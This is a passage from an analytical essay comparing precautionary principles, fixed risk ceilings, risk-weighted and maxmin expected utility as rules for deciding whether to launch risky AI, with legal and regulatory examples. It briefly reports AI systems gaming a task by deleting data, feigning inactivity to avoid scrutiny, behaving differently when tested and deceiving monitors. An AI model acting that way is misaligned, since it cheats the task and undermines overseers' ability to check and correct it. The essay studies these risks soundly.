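When governments restrict a technology, they are more likely to cite the precautionary principle than maximin or minimax regret, which they seldom mention. The principle is a family of rules requiring protection against serious harm before anyone has proved the harm or worked out its probability. Engineers and safety regulators often use fixed risk limits instead, which cap the probability of catastrophe, *p*, whatever the benefits. The principle appeals to people who think nobody can estimate *p*, while a fixed limit looks useless without an estimate. However, workable versions of the principle tend to contain an unstated limit on *p*.

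### Harm, evidence and response

A precautionary principle has three parts: how bad the possible harm must be, how much evidence of it there must be, and what someone must then do about it. Changing any one of them can turn a principle that is obviously true into one that bans an activity.

Governments adopted the best-known version of the precautionary principle at the United Nations summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. This version is weak because it rules out little more than the argument that nobody need act on a danger until scientists have proved it. People who use expected value already accept it, since they count a 10% chance of harm as a tenth of the harm without waiting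 for proof. A government could endorse the declaration and still launch an AI system with a 50% risk of catastrophe, if it judged that no precaution was cost-effective.

Strong versions of the precautionary principle make the developer prove that a product is safe. In 1998, scientists, lawyers and campaigners meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, declared that the proponent of an activity, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof. Two other versions, from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner and from Sunstein, lie between the weak and strong ones.

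| Version | How bad the harm must be | How much evidence | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible | A threat, without full certainty | Cost-effective measures |
| Burden on the developer | Harm to health or the environment | A suspicion | No launch until the developer shows it is safe |
| Gardiner | An outcome people can hardly accept | A realistic threat of unknown probability | Avoid the worst case, if that gives up little |
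| Sunstein | Catastrophe | Unknown probability | Strong measures, depending on what they give up |

Writers can easily slide from one version of the principle to another. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) first describes it much as the Rio Declaration does, as a reason not to postpone preventive measures. A few pages later, the paper describes it as requiring "extreme caution" whenever an innovation might do serious harm and the probability is unclear. A committee could launch at a 10% risk under the first description but could hardly do so under the second, so an argument for the first does not establish the second.

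### Who has to prove what

Moving the burden of proof can reverse a decision even if the tolerable risk stays the same. Suppose the committee uses expected value, so its cut-off is 90%, and knows only that the risk is in Hinton's range of 1% to 99%. If the developer must prove that the risk is below 90%, it can't, so the committee doesn't launch. If opponents must prove that the risk is above 90%, they can't either, so the committee launches. The burden stops mattering once the evidence puts the whole range on one side of the cut-off. If tests narrowed the range to between 20% and 40%, the developer could prove that the risk is below a cut-off of 90%, and opponents could prove that it is above a cut-off of 2%.

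A rule that puts the burden of proof on developers also needs a standard of proof. If developers had to be certain that a system was harmless, the cut-off for acceptable risk would be zero and nobody could ever launch anything new. Drug companies instead have to produce a specified kind of evidence, and regulators accept that a few approved drugs will later turn out to be dangerous.

Tomasik's *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* illustrates a problem with assuming the worst until someone proves otherwise. He imagines two new pesticides, each tested in one preliminary study. Pesticide A looks very likely to cause cancer, and pesticide B shows no sign of it. Since neither result is certain, a regulator who assumes the worst must treat both as seriously carcinogenic and put as much effort into controlling B as A. Tomasik thinks it is more useful to say that A has a 0.9 chance of causing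 cancer and B a 0.4 chance, even though these numbers are inexact and somewhat arbitrary.

His other example involves dioxin, a potent carcinogen that forms when mills bleach paper with chlorine. Suppose a new bleach works equally well, costs the same, and produces different by-products that nobody has studied. A mill that assumes the worst has to treat the new by-products as perhaps as toxic as dioxin, so it has no reason to switch. But they are probably less toxic, so the mill should switch at once. The example counts against the view that caution always favours the familiar option, because chlorine bleaching is already known to be dangerous.

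Tomasik directs these criticisms at popular, simplified forms of the principle. He also argues that expected-value reasoning itself supports great caution with unprecedented technologies. If molecular nanotechnology works, people can have it for billions of years, so there is no hurry. If it goes wrong, it could increase suffering indefinitely. A short delay therefore gives up a tiny share of the benefit and might prevent a permanent loss. He adds that altruists cannot be excessively cautious, because less careful developers might overtake them, and he would prefer coordination along the lines of arms control to a race. His argument relies on being able to launch later, so it does not lower the expected-value cut-off in the shared example, where refraining is permanent.

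### Gardiner's version and the realistic threat

Gardiner's 2006 *core precautionary principle* is meant to identify the cases in which assuming the worst makes sense. As Sunstein recounts, Gardiner begins with a choice between two options. In the first, you either receive $100 or are shot, and in the second, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the probabilities, it seems foolhardy to risk being shot for an extra $50. Sunstein notes that the first option might well be better if you knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million and that the slap was almost certain.

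Gardiner therefore limits the principle to cases that meet Rawls's conditions for maximin: no reliable probabilities, an unacceptable worst case, and little to gain by risking it. He thought that climate change and genetically modified crops both qualified, and argued that the world economy could manage the large cost of stabilizing emissions. Sunstein disagrees, because a country that tried to eliminate the worst case would probably face far higher energy prices, unemployment and poverty, which matter to people. He also considers genetically modified crops a badly outdated example of a looming catastrophe, and takes this as a warning about applying such arguments to particular technologies.

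The third condition raises the same difficulty for AI. It fails in the shared example because success is worth so much more than the status quo, so Gardiner's principle cannot support a refusal in that case.

Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. Without this filter, a committee would have to guard against every imaginable disaster. Sunstein finds this puzzling because people who can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic must know something about its probability. He suggests that Gardiner must mean cases where we know that some likelihoods are trivial but cannot put a number on the nontrivial ones.

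The legal scholar Phillips-Robins (2022) extends the objection in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*. The right threshold presumably differs between dangers. A 0.01% risk of an accident at a nuclear plant might be acceptable, while a 0.001% risk of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory is not. Regulators need numbers to set such thresholds, and he concludes that they might as well use those numbers in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

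That conclusion goes too far. A committee may be confident that the risk from AI is above one in a million and still have no idea whether it is 5% or 50%. The filter requires only the first judgement, while expected value may require the second. But the filter does turn the principle into a fixed risk limit with an unspecified value. If a threat counts as realistic when its probability is at least *f*, and we leave out background risk, the committee ignores the danger and launches below *f*, but guards against the worst case and refrains at *f* or above.

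Legislators also tend to leave the probability threshold unspecified. The July 2026 text of *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the US Congress, refers to "a foreseeable and material risk" and includes among the dangers a model that evades the control of its developer or user. It excludes harm from information that people could already find in much the same form elsewhere. "Foreseeable and material" serves the same purpose as Gardiner's "realistic", and someone would eventually have to decide whether a risk of one in 10,000 is material.

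### Sunstein's catastrophic-harm principle

Sunstein's *catastrophic harm precautionary principle* calls for elaborate precautions against potentially horrific risks when nobody can assign probabilities to the worst cases. Unlike Gardiner, he would not limit strong precautions to cases where they cost almost nothing.

Sunstein weighs how bad the worst case is against what people would lose by avoiding it, as he does in his partial defence of maximin. Suppose one option is worth 10 at best and −5 at worst, and another is worth 15 at best and −6 at worst. Maximin favours the first, but he thinks the choice should depend on what the numbers stand for. If the difference between −5 and −6 hardly matters and the difference between 10 and 15 matters a lot, the second option is better. If the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, the first is much more attractive.

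This version gives no cut-off for the shared example, because people who compare the two losses without probabilities will reach different answers. Sunstein also mentions a more modest foundation for the principle, limited risk aversion about catastrophes. The committee can then use probabilities and give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

### Lawyers for and against precaution with AI

Much of the argument over AI has been about whether governments should act while the risks are uncertain. Two computer scientists who write the newsletter AI Snake Oil argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, and that the state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The law professor Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that this limit on state power would invalidate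 many existing laws. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities. He recommends maximin for AI because the technology's path is uncertain and, by his account, most experts put the chance of extinction or an equivalent outcome at 10% or higher.

Tokson also defends the estimates themselves. He divides the danger into stages and looks for precedents for each. The first is whether AI could surpass people generally, and the precedent is that it already beats them at chess and Go. The next is whether a more capable system would pursue the wrong goals. Here he cites one system that was trained to sort data quickly and learned to delete it because that was fastest, and another that pretended to be inactive to avoid scrutiny. The last is what might follow, and the precedent is that other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the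 earlier rate since humans came to dominate the planet. Multiplying the probabilities of the stages gives an estimate for the whole.

The two halves of this defence are hard to reconcile. If the estimates are good enough to use, the committee has probabilities, and the usual case for maximin no longer applies. If they are not, the experts' 10% estimate cannot be used to show that the danger is substantial. Tokson also sensibly grants that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers judged that AI's uncertain benefits outweighed its uncertain harms, a concession that someone using maximin would not make.

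The weakness matters less because the law Tokson was defending was mild. California's SB 1047, which the state's governor vetoed 13 days after the article appeared, would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. Suppose that such requirements reduced the value of success from 10 to 9.9 and the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 8%. The expected value of launching would rise from 9 to about 9.1, which would justify the requirements without maximin or a precautionary principle. The choice of rule makes a difference when the proposal is to stop development.

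Druzin and colleagues argue that international law obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction, even without scientific agreement about its probability. They base this obligation on both the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law, and the right to life, which they say places a positive duty on states to protect people. They find that current laws do not meet this obligation. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires mechanisms for safely deactivating certain systems but does not directly address extinction.

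If Druzin and colleagues are right, a government cannot lawfully ignore the danger, but what else it must do is less clear. As they acknowledge, lawyers still debate the exact content of the principle. A state that funded safety tests and required an off switch could say that it had reduced the risk, then allow a launch with the risk still at 5%. The right to life also protects people AI might cure, and the duty by itself does not determine how to weigh their lives against those of people AI might kill.

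Phillips-Robins rejects the precautionary principle. Writing for the Institute for Law and AI, he proposes changes to Circular A-4, the guidance US agencies use to analyse regulations. He wants agencies to quantify the costs and benefits of policies on catastrophic risk, as they do for other policies. He follows Friedman in rejecting deep uncertainty, since even a regulator who does nothing about a danger is in effect betting that the costs of acting outweigh the benefits.

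He also thinks the principle gives no direction when there are catastrophic risks on both sides. Research on new pathogens might stop the next pandemic or start it, and AI might cure the worst diseases or destroy humanity. Someone who applied the principle evenly to the shared example would have to reject both launching and refraining, because either might end in catastrophe. Supporters can avoid this contradiction by applying the principle only to new activities, but they then need a reason to treat a death caused by a new technology as worse than a death the technology would have prevented.

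Phillips-Robins objects that even when the direction is clear, the principle gives officials little guidance beyond that they should do something. A government that fears a pandemic can choose among many partial measures, some of them incompatible, and none eliminates the danger. To choose well, it has to know how much each measure reduces the risk and what it costs.

But he does not fully trust the numbers. Many catastrophes have *fat-tailed* distributions, in which extreme events are far more common than in a bell curve. Climate scientists, for example, give about a 5% chance that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by more than five degrees. A bell curve would leave little chance of warming above about six degrees, while a fat-tailed distribution with the same 5% would put the chance of more than ten degrees above 1%. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that, on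 certain assumptions, such tails make the expected loss infinite, so society should spend almost everything it has on prevention. Phillips-Robins replies that even extinction is a finite loss, but the answer then depends heavily on the limit analysts set for the loss.

He therefore wants agencies to give a plausible argument in words alongside their calculations, especially when a result depends on a tiny probability of an enormous effect. This is good administrative practice, but it is not a decision rule. In the shared example, the calculation favours launching at a 50% risk. If the committee finds no convincing argument in words for launching, Phillips-Robins's proposal doesn't determine whether it should launch. His main complaint about the precautionary principle, that it doesn't determine what to do, also applies to his own proposal.

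### The price of precaution

Precautions require people to give things up, including benefits they would otherwise have had, and can create new dangers. A precautionary principle that sets no limit on these sacrifices and dangers leads to absurd results when the possible harm is extinction. Almost any activity might contribute to extinction in some way, and another study could always make people slightly more certain. A society that followed such a principle would end up neglecting clean water and working hospitals to investigate remote possibilities.

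An expected-value calculation automatically limits how much to spend on reducing a risk. Phillips-Robins cites the judge Richard Posner's minimum estimate of $600 trillion for the cost of human extinction. At that value, removing a one-in-a-million risk of extinction is worth up to $600 million, and a one-in-a-billion risk up to $600,000. Posner's example was the particle accelerator, which some scientists thought had a tiny chance of producing a type of matter that would collapse the Earth. If the loss were valued much more highly, even a far-fetched claim of this sort could justify banning accelerators. Phillips-Robins answers that a claim should become less credible as its alleged stakes grow. For example, it is believable that a policy could save ten lives, but a claim that it could save billions suggests a mistake in the analysis.

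This answer works better for speculative harms in general than for AI, where many researchers who know the technology take the danger seriously. It also doesn't help with the opposite problem, in which a technology's benefits are so large that they outweigh almost any risk.

In the shared example, if the committee refuses the risk at *p* = 10%, it gives up 8.02 units of expected value and lowers the chance of catastrophe by eight percentage points. That is about one unit per point, and one unit is the value of the whole world as it is now. If it refuses at *p* = 3%, it gives up 8.72 units to lower the chance by one point, which is almost nine times as much per point.

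A committee could decide to give up at most one unit for each percentage point of risk it avoids. Its cut-off would then be about 10%, the same as with a fixed penalty of 100 for catastrophe. With such a limit, applying the precautionary principle again requires a calculation with probabilities.

A regulator that distrusts such calculations could instead set in advance a budget for safety research and a date by which it will decide on the evidence it then has. The date would be somewhat arbitrary, but it may be better than none, because agencies tend to find reasons to extend large investigations that have no agreed end.

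### A ceiling that no benefit can buy out

Under a fixed risk limit, as in Roumasset's rule for rice farmers, the committee discards every option whose probability of catastrophe exceeds a ceiling, *L*, then chooses the remaining option with the highest expected value. If refraining carries no risk, it is always allowed, and the cut-off for launching, *p*\*, equals *L* for any *G* large enough to make launching worthwhile. A ceiling of 1% gives *p*\* = 1%, and a ceiling of one in a million gives *p*\* = 0.0001%.

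With the 2% background risk, however, refraining exceeds both ceilings. If the risk from launching is 0.5%, launching passes the 1% ceiling and refraining does not, so the committee must launch. If the risk from launching is 1.5%, neither option passes, and the committee needs a further instruction.

| How the committee applies the ceiling | Cut-off with a 1% ceiling | Cut-off with a one-in-a-million ceiling |
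|---|---|---|
| To total risk; if nothing passes, choose the lowest risk | 2% | 2% |
| To total risk; if nothing passes, choose the highest expected value | 90% | 90% |
| To total risk; if nothing passes, refrain | 1% | 0.0001% |
| Only to risk that the launch itself causes | 1% | 0.0001% |
| To the increase in risk compared with refraining | 3% | 2.0001% |

With the first instruction, which is Roumasset's, the committee ends up following maxipok, because both ceilings are below the background risk.

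Most people who call for a very low ceiling probably mean it to cover only the risk that the launch causes. A nuclear regulator, for example, would not license a dangerous reactor just because coal smoke is killing people nearby. This approach treats causing a catastrophe as worse than failing to prevent one. Many people accept that for individuals, but it is harder to accept for a committee that acts for all of humanity. With a one-in-a-million ceiling, the committee would refuse a system with a 0.1% chance of ending the world, even if the world had a 2% chance of ending without it.

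Under a fixed ceiling, a tiny difference in risk can also outweigh a huge difference in benefit. With a ceiling of 5%, the committee would launch at a risk of 4.9% for a world only 10% better, but refuse a risk of 5.1% for a world a million times better. Defenders can reply that speed limits and drug standards have the same fault, and that a clear limit is harder to argue around than a calculation. This is a serious advantage when the people who estimate the benefits will also profit from them. It justifies having a limit, but doesn't show what the limit should be.

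A ceiling on the risk of each launch also does not limit the total risk. If 50 companies each launched a system with a 1% risk of catastrophe, and the risks were independent, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one system would cause a catastrophe. A ceiling meant to protect humanity therefore has to either apply to all developers' combined risk or fall as the number of developers grows.

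### Where safety regulators got their numbers

Regulators in other industries mostly set their limits by comparison with risks people already faced. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death for people living nearby. Americans' annual risk of dying in an accident was then about five in 10,000, so a plant could add about one in two million a year.

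Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in guidance that grew out of an inquiry into a nuclear power station, treated an annual risk of death of one in 1,000 as the most workers should face, roughly the risk people already faced in the most dangerous ordinary jobs. It set a limit of one in 10,000 for members of the public and regarded anything below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the upper limit and one in a million, operators must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they were worth. This requirement corrects a flaw in the simple ceiling, which gives a company with a 0.9% risk and a 1% limit no obligation to become safer.

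Applying these methods to AI gives very different limits depending on the comparison. If AI could raise the 2% background risk by no more than a thousandth of its current level, the ceiling would be one in 50,000. But limits on individual risk are the same whether an accident would kill one person or everyone. British guidance from 2001 sets a separate standard for large accidents: one that kills 50 or more people should have an annual probability below one in 5,000. If the permitted probability fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the ceiling for an accident that killed eight billion people would be one in 800 billion a year. Nobody designed the standard for that use, and the result is far below any plausible risk from asteroids. Still, it suggests that a limit of one in a million on the chance of extinction is not especially strict by industrial norms.

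The physicist Arthur Compton may have been the first person to set a limit on the acceptable risk of destroying the world. While planning the atomic bomb, physicists considered whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the odds had been worse than about three in a million. Later readers often mistook this limit for an estimate of the danger, as people did with Aaronson's 2%. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues called the probability that humanity loses control of advanced AI the *Compton constant*, and Tegmark urged companies to calculate it.

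Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has argued for years that developers should have to show numerically that the risk from their systems is very low, as operators of nuclear plants do. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung are more cautious about using such numbers directly. In a 2024 paper on risk thresholds for frontier AI, they recommend that companies state how much risk is too much, for example by limiting how far a system may raise the likelihood of a given amount of damage. But because risk estimates are unreliable, they would have companies use these thresholds mainly to set *capability thresholds*, such as whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and then base most decisions on capability tests. They regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set the underlying risk limits.

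### Can anyone show that a risk is one in a million?

Direct testing can show that a failure rate is below 1% if the events can be safely repeated. If a system passes 299 independent trials without a failure, its developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. The trials also have to resemble real use, and a system that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently once it is deployed.

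Aviation regulators expect aircraft systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Manufacturers cannot test for failures that rare, so they calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts and rely on backups that fail independently. Three AI safeguards that each failed once in 100 times would all fail together only once in a million times if their failures were unrelated. If, in one failure out of ten, whatever defeats the first safeguard also defeats the other two, the risk rises to about one in 1,000. The assumption of independence is doubtful because an AI system that can deceive one monitor may well be able to deceive the next.

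Tokson's method of multiplying the probabilities of stages has a similar problem. Suppose an extinction scenario has three stages, each with an estimated 10% chance given the ones before. Multiplying them gives a 0.1% chance of extinction. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.004% to 2.7%. That range includes the 1% ceiling, and all of it is above one in a million.

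Very low ceilings are even harder to meet given Bostrom's point that the analysis itself may be flawed. If a serious error in the safety case would mean that the true risk was 30%, the chance of such an error must be below one in 300,000 for the overall risk to be below one in a million. Few arguments about a new technology deserve that much confidence. A developer required to prove that the risk of extinction was below one in a million could not currently do so, whatever the true risk, so the requirement would amount to a ban until the science improves. People who want a ban may favour the ceiling for this reason, but they should not present it as a standard that a careful company could meet today.

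### Proposals for AI

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. This is a strong precautionary principle because it makes prohibition the default, puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, and allows no exceptions for potential benefits. Unlike under maximin, a committee could launch at a risk above zero once enough scientists called that risk safe. The Statement gives no numerical limit, so the cut-off depends on what scientists mean by "safely". The demand for public support resembles Häggström's requirement of consent, and would stand even if everyone agreed that the risk was negligible.

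US officials already have some influence over AI model releases. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, OpenAI first launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request, and released it broadly after the Trump administration approved it in July 2026. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December 2026 according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service, would put this kind of approval into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime, in which developers of advanced models need approval before a release and independent organizations verify the models.

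Licensing reverses the burden of proof, because a company must satisfy the government before it launches instead of being free to launch unless the government finds a reason to intervene. This matters a great deal when the evidence is poor. But licensing is compatible with any decision rule, because officials still need a standard for granting licences. An official who followed expected value with the payoffs in the shared example would approve a model with an 80% risk, while one who applied a ceiling of one in a million would approve hardly anything.

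Two rival proposals would leave that standard to different people. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft in early December 2026, would require models to meet government safety standards, which could put a fixed risk limit into American law. The commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and officials could limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the bills, but note that most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, but it would also let the government block dangerous models. None of the three bills had become law.

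The bills also differ over what counts as a launch. The MONITOR Act requires approval before release, while the SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators inside AI companies test models before the companies use them, even internally. A system could escape its developer's control before release. If much of the risk comes at that stage, a committee that votes only on release would vote after the developer had already taken part of the risk.

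## Weighting bad outcomes and using ranges of probability

A bad outcome counts in proportion to its probability under expected value, while only the worst outcome counts under maximin. Some rules fall between these extremes. A committee can keep a single probability for each outcome but give extra weight to the bad ones, or it can replace the single probability with a range and pay most attention to its pessimistic end.

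### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, applies a rule she had developed earlier, called *risk-weighted expected utility*. A person using it lists an option's outcomes from worst to best. They start with the value of the worst outcome, then add each improvement on it, multiplied by a function, *r*, of the probability of getting at least that much:

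*u*₁ + *r*(*P*₂)(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + … + *r*(*Pₙ*)(*uₙ* − *uₙ*₋₁)

Here *u*₁ is the worst value, *uₙ* is the best, and *P*ᵢ is the probability of getting at least *u*ᵢ. If *r*(*x*) = *x*, the result is the ordinary expected value.

Buchak's example is a job at a start-up. The company has a 20% chance of failing, which is worth 1 to you, a 50% chance of moderate success, worth 4, a 29% chance of great success, worth 6, and a 1% chance of amazing success, worth 7. You are certain to get at least 1. You have an 80% chance of gaining another 3, a 30% chance of another 2 after that, and a 1% chance of the final 1, so the expected value is 4.01. If *r*(*x*) = *x*², the three probabilities shrink to 64%, 9% and 0.01%, and the score falls to 3.10. The best outcomes lose the most weight, but every outcome still affects the score.

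In the shared example, squaring the probabilities gives launching a score of 10(1 − *p*)² and refraining a score of 0.98², or about 0.96. The cut-off falls from 90% to 69%. For any function of the form *r*(*x*) = *xᵏ*, the cut-off is

*p*\* = 1 − (1 − *b*)/*G*^(1/*k*)

| Exponent, *k* | Weight on the worse half of outcomes | Cut-off, catastrophe worth 0 | Cut-off, catastrophe worth −20 |
|---|---|---|---|
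| 1 (expected value) | 50% | 90% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 65% | 79% | 23% |
| 2 | 75% | 69% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 82% | 61% | 15% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 22% | 5% |

As *k* grows, the cut-off approaches 2%, the same as under maxipok. It does not approach zero, because refraining can end in the same catastrophe as launching, just with a different probability.

Buchak does not think every exponent is reasonable. She suggests, very speculatively, that caring five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half is close to the most that is reasonable, which corresponds to an exponent of about 2.6 and a cut-off of 60%. A committee member with an exponent of 2.5 who refuses a 10% risk must still think that success would be less than 24% better than the status quo. The threshold under plain expected value was 9%, so risk aversion explains only a little of that vote.

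### Risk aversion without diminishing returns

Diminishing returns can produce the same cut-offs. In the shared example, raising the 10 to Bostrom's power of 0.74 has the same effect as using an exponent of 1.35 in *r*. But diminishing returns change how good an outcome is, whereas Buchak's function changes how much weight a chance of that outcome gets, given its value.

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022) distinguishes attitudes to risk from diminishing returns using the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected value, 50, but it seems sensible for Sheila to choose the first. Her returns do not diminish, so Pettigrew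 attributes her choice to her attitude to risk, and an exponent of just 1.03 is enough to explain it.

A reader's comment on the forum post *Longtermism risk and extinction* points out that Sheila's choice could have other explanations, such as how she would feel if she arrived and found no birds. The number of species would then not measure how good each outcome is for her. This is a fair objection to the example but less relevant to AI, because nobody would be left after extinction to feel disappointed.

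Buchak's defence of the rule begins with the idea that a decision rule is a means of getting what one values. Suppose a successful music career is worth 10 to you, a successful legal career 1, and failure at either 0. You have a 10% chance of succeeding in music and a 99% chance in law. Music has a slightly higher expected value, 1 against 0.99, but you have only one life and will get one of these outcomes, not their average. Buchak thinks you may reasonably care more about avoiding a bad outcome or more about the chance of a very good one, and that no argument shows one aim to be better. But it would be overcautious to choose law if you had a 98% chance of succeeding in music, and reckless to choose music if you had a 0.1% chance.

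She adds that attitudes to risk matter most when people make a choice only once and its possible outcomes differ greatly. If people can choose repeatedly between a certain $4 and a coin flip for $10, nearly everyone should flip, since their average winnings per flip will almost certainly be close to $5. If they can choose only once, they may reasonably disagree about whether to flip. Humanity launches only once, so the committee has more room for such disagreement than an insurer does.

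### The independence axiom

Many economists and philosophers reject Buchak's rule because it violates the *independence axiom*. Roughly, this axiom requires that when two options lead to the same result in some circumstances, that result should not affect the choice between them.

Suppose the committee's vote takes effect only if a coin lands heads. On tails, something else determines humanity's future. This example leaves out background risk, sets *p* at 60% and squares the probabilities. If tails means extinction, voting to launch scores 0.40 and voting to refrain scores 0.25, so the committee should vote to launch. If tails means that the status quo continues, voting to launch scores 0.85 and voting to refrain scores 1, so it should vote to refrain. Launching has the higher expected value in both cases.

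It seems odd for the vote to depend on what happens when the vote has no effect. A defender can reply that the committee is judging its prospects as a whole. If tails means that the status quo continues, a vote to launch introduces the only danger humanity faces. If tails means extinction, the danger is already large, and protecting the small remaining chance of an ordinary future achieves less. Such preferences are also common. Pettigrew credits the economist Maurice Allais with first exposing the problem in 1953, using a set of four gambles. Many people have preferences among these gambles that are inconsistent with expected utility, whatever values are assigned to the outcomes.

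### From risk aversion to precaution

Buchak uses her rule both to justify the precautionary principle and to limit it. She imagines a choice between two climate policies. If people may emit freely, there is a 5% chance of drastic warming, worth −10,000 to future people, and a 95% chance of an outcome worth 500. If governments restrict emissions, the chance of drastic warming falls to 1%, but the good outcome is worth 0. On average, future people do better with free emissions (−25) than with restrictions (−100). With an exponent of 2.5, however, restrictions score much higher, at about −248 compared with −764 for free emissions. An exponent as low as 1.2 is enough for restrictions to score higher.

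Nobody can ask future people how they feel about risk. Buchak proposes that someone choosing for another person should assume "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason" unless they know that the person feels otherwise. She compares this to driving a carpool with broken seatbelts. The driver needs the passengers' permission to take them in the unsafe car, but doesn't need it to repair the seatbelts and make everyone late, even if all of them would rather have taken the risk. She concludes that climate policy should be very cautious, but that a high enough cost could still outweigh the benefits of precautions. Her approach, unlike maximin, still gives weight to good outcomes.

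The same presumption has much less effect in the shared example, where the cut-off stays at 60%. Buchak's climate case favours precaution because the disaster is twenty times as bad as the good outcome is good. When success is worth ten times the status quo and extinction is worth 0, even the most cautious attitude she considers reasonable permits a gamble in which extinction is more likely than success. Buchak leaves open what to do about a policy that might be wonderful for present people and terrible for future ones, which is how many people see advanced AI.

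Pettigrew thinks her presumption is too strong. If there were only a one-in-a-million chance that someone would object to a risk, that person could hardly blame you for taking it on their behalf. He also thinks it is permissible to build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people fear them. He would instead give cautious people extra weight. In his example, eight climbers are roped together, and their leader must decide without consulting them whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. Five would go on and three would turn back. Since a fall would badly injure everyone, Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back. If he is right, majority support for launching would not be enough to justify a launch.

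### When risk aversion favours extinction

Pettigrew also shows that risk aversion can undermine the case for preventing extinction. In his model, a donor can pay to make human extinction slightly less likely, pay to make a painless extinction slightly more likely, or do nothing. The model measures value in years of human life at an extraordinary level of pleasure.

| Future | Value | Probability if the donor does nothing | Weight with an exponent of 1.5 |
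|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

Suppose a donation lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000 and raises the other probabilities in proportion, making both the happy and the miserable future more likely. The happy one is a hundred times as probable, so the donation adds about a billion units of expected value. But with an exponent of 1.5, the miserable future gets almost five times the weight of the happy one, so the donation makes things worse and the donor should prefer the charity that works towards extinction.

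Pettigrew does not recommend giving to such a charity. He expects many readers to treat the conclusion as a reason to reject one of the premises, and says he does not know what to conclude himself. The result holds across large changes in the probability of extinction but is sensitive to other assumptions. On his numbers, the ranking reverses if the exponent is 1.4 instead of 1.5. It also reverses if art, science and other achievements make the happy future three times as good without making the miserable one any worse. With an exponent of 1.6, however, even making the happy future eight times as good would not reverse the ranking.

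*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, a reply in the same journal, observes that a risk-averse person might do better to reduce the dangers of a miserable future directly than to prevent that future by ending humanity. Pettigrew's own tests lend this some support. When both charities also spend money on improving surviving futures, a small improvement is enough to make the charity that prevents extinction the better choice at an exponent of 1.5, though for slightly more risk-averse donors the improvement must be much larger.

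The reply also notes that present actions affect who will exist and what attitudes to risk those people will have. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* points out that no known way of combining people's attitudes to risk both respects those attitudes and works when different choices bring different people into existence. This weakens any attempt, including Buchak's, to base AI policy on what future people would accept. It does not affect a committee that acts on its own aversion to risk.

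Nothing in the shared example is worse than extinction, so a risk-averse committee never has a reason to seek extinction. If the committee thought either choice might lead to vast and permanent misery, greater risk aversion could make it less averse to extinction.

### The lowest expected value in a range

All these calculations require a single value for *p*. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for people who cannot give one. Under this rule, called *maxmin expected utility*, the decision maker keeps a set of probabilities, calculates each option's expected value under each one, and judges the option by the lowest result.

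Suppose the committee believes only that *p* is between 1% and 95%. The expected value of launching then ranges from 9.9 to 0.5, and since 0.5 is less than the 0.98 from refraining, the committee refuses to launch. If it had used the midpoint of 48%, the expected value of launching would have been 5.2, and the committee would have launched.

When the background risk is known, the 90% cut-off from expected value still applies, but to the top of the range instead of the best guess. A range of 10% to 20% passes and one of 1% to 99% fails. If catastrophe is worth −20, the cut-off falls to 31%, so Amodei's 10% to 25% passes and a range of 10% to 40% fails. The rule is far less strict than maximin whenever people can rule out the highest probabilities. Better evidence can also change the decision even if it doesn't show that the risk is zero.

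When the background risk *b* is also uncertain, the committee judges refraining by the highest plausible *b*. If *b* could be as high as 30%, refraining scores 0.70 and the highest tolerable *p* rises to 93%. The committee assesses each option under the beliefs least favourable to it, without having to think that both sets of beliefs are true at once.

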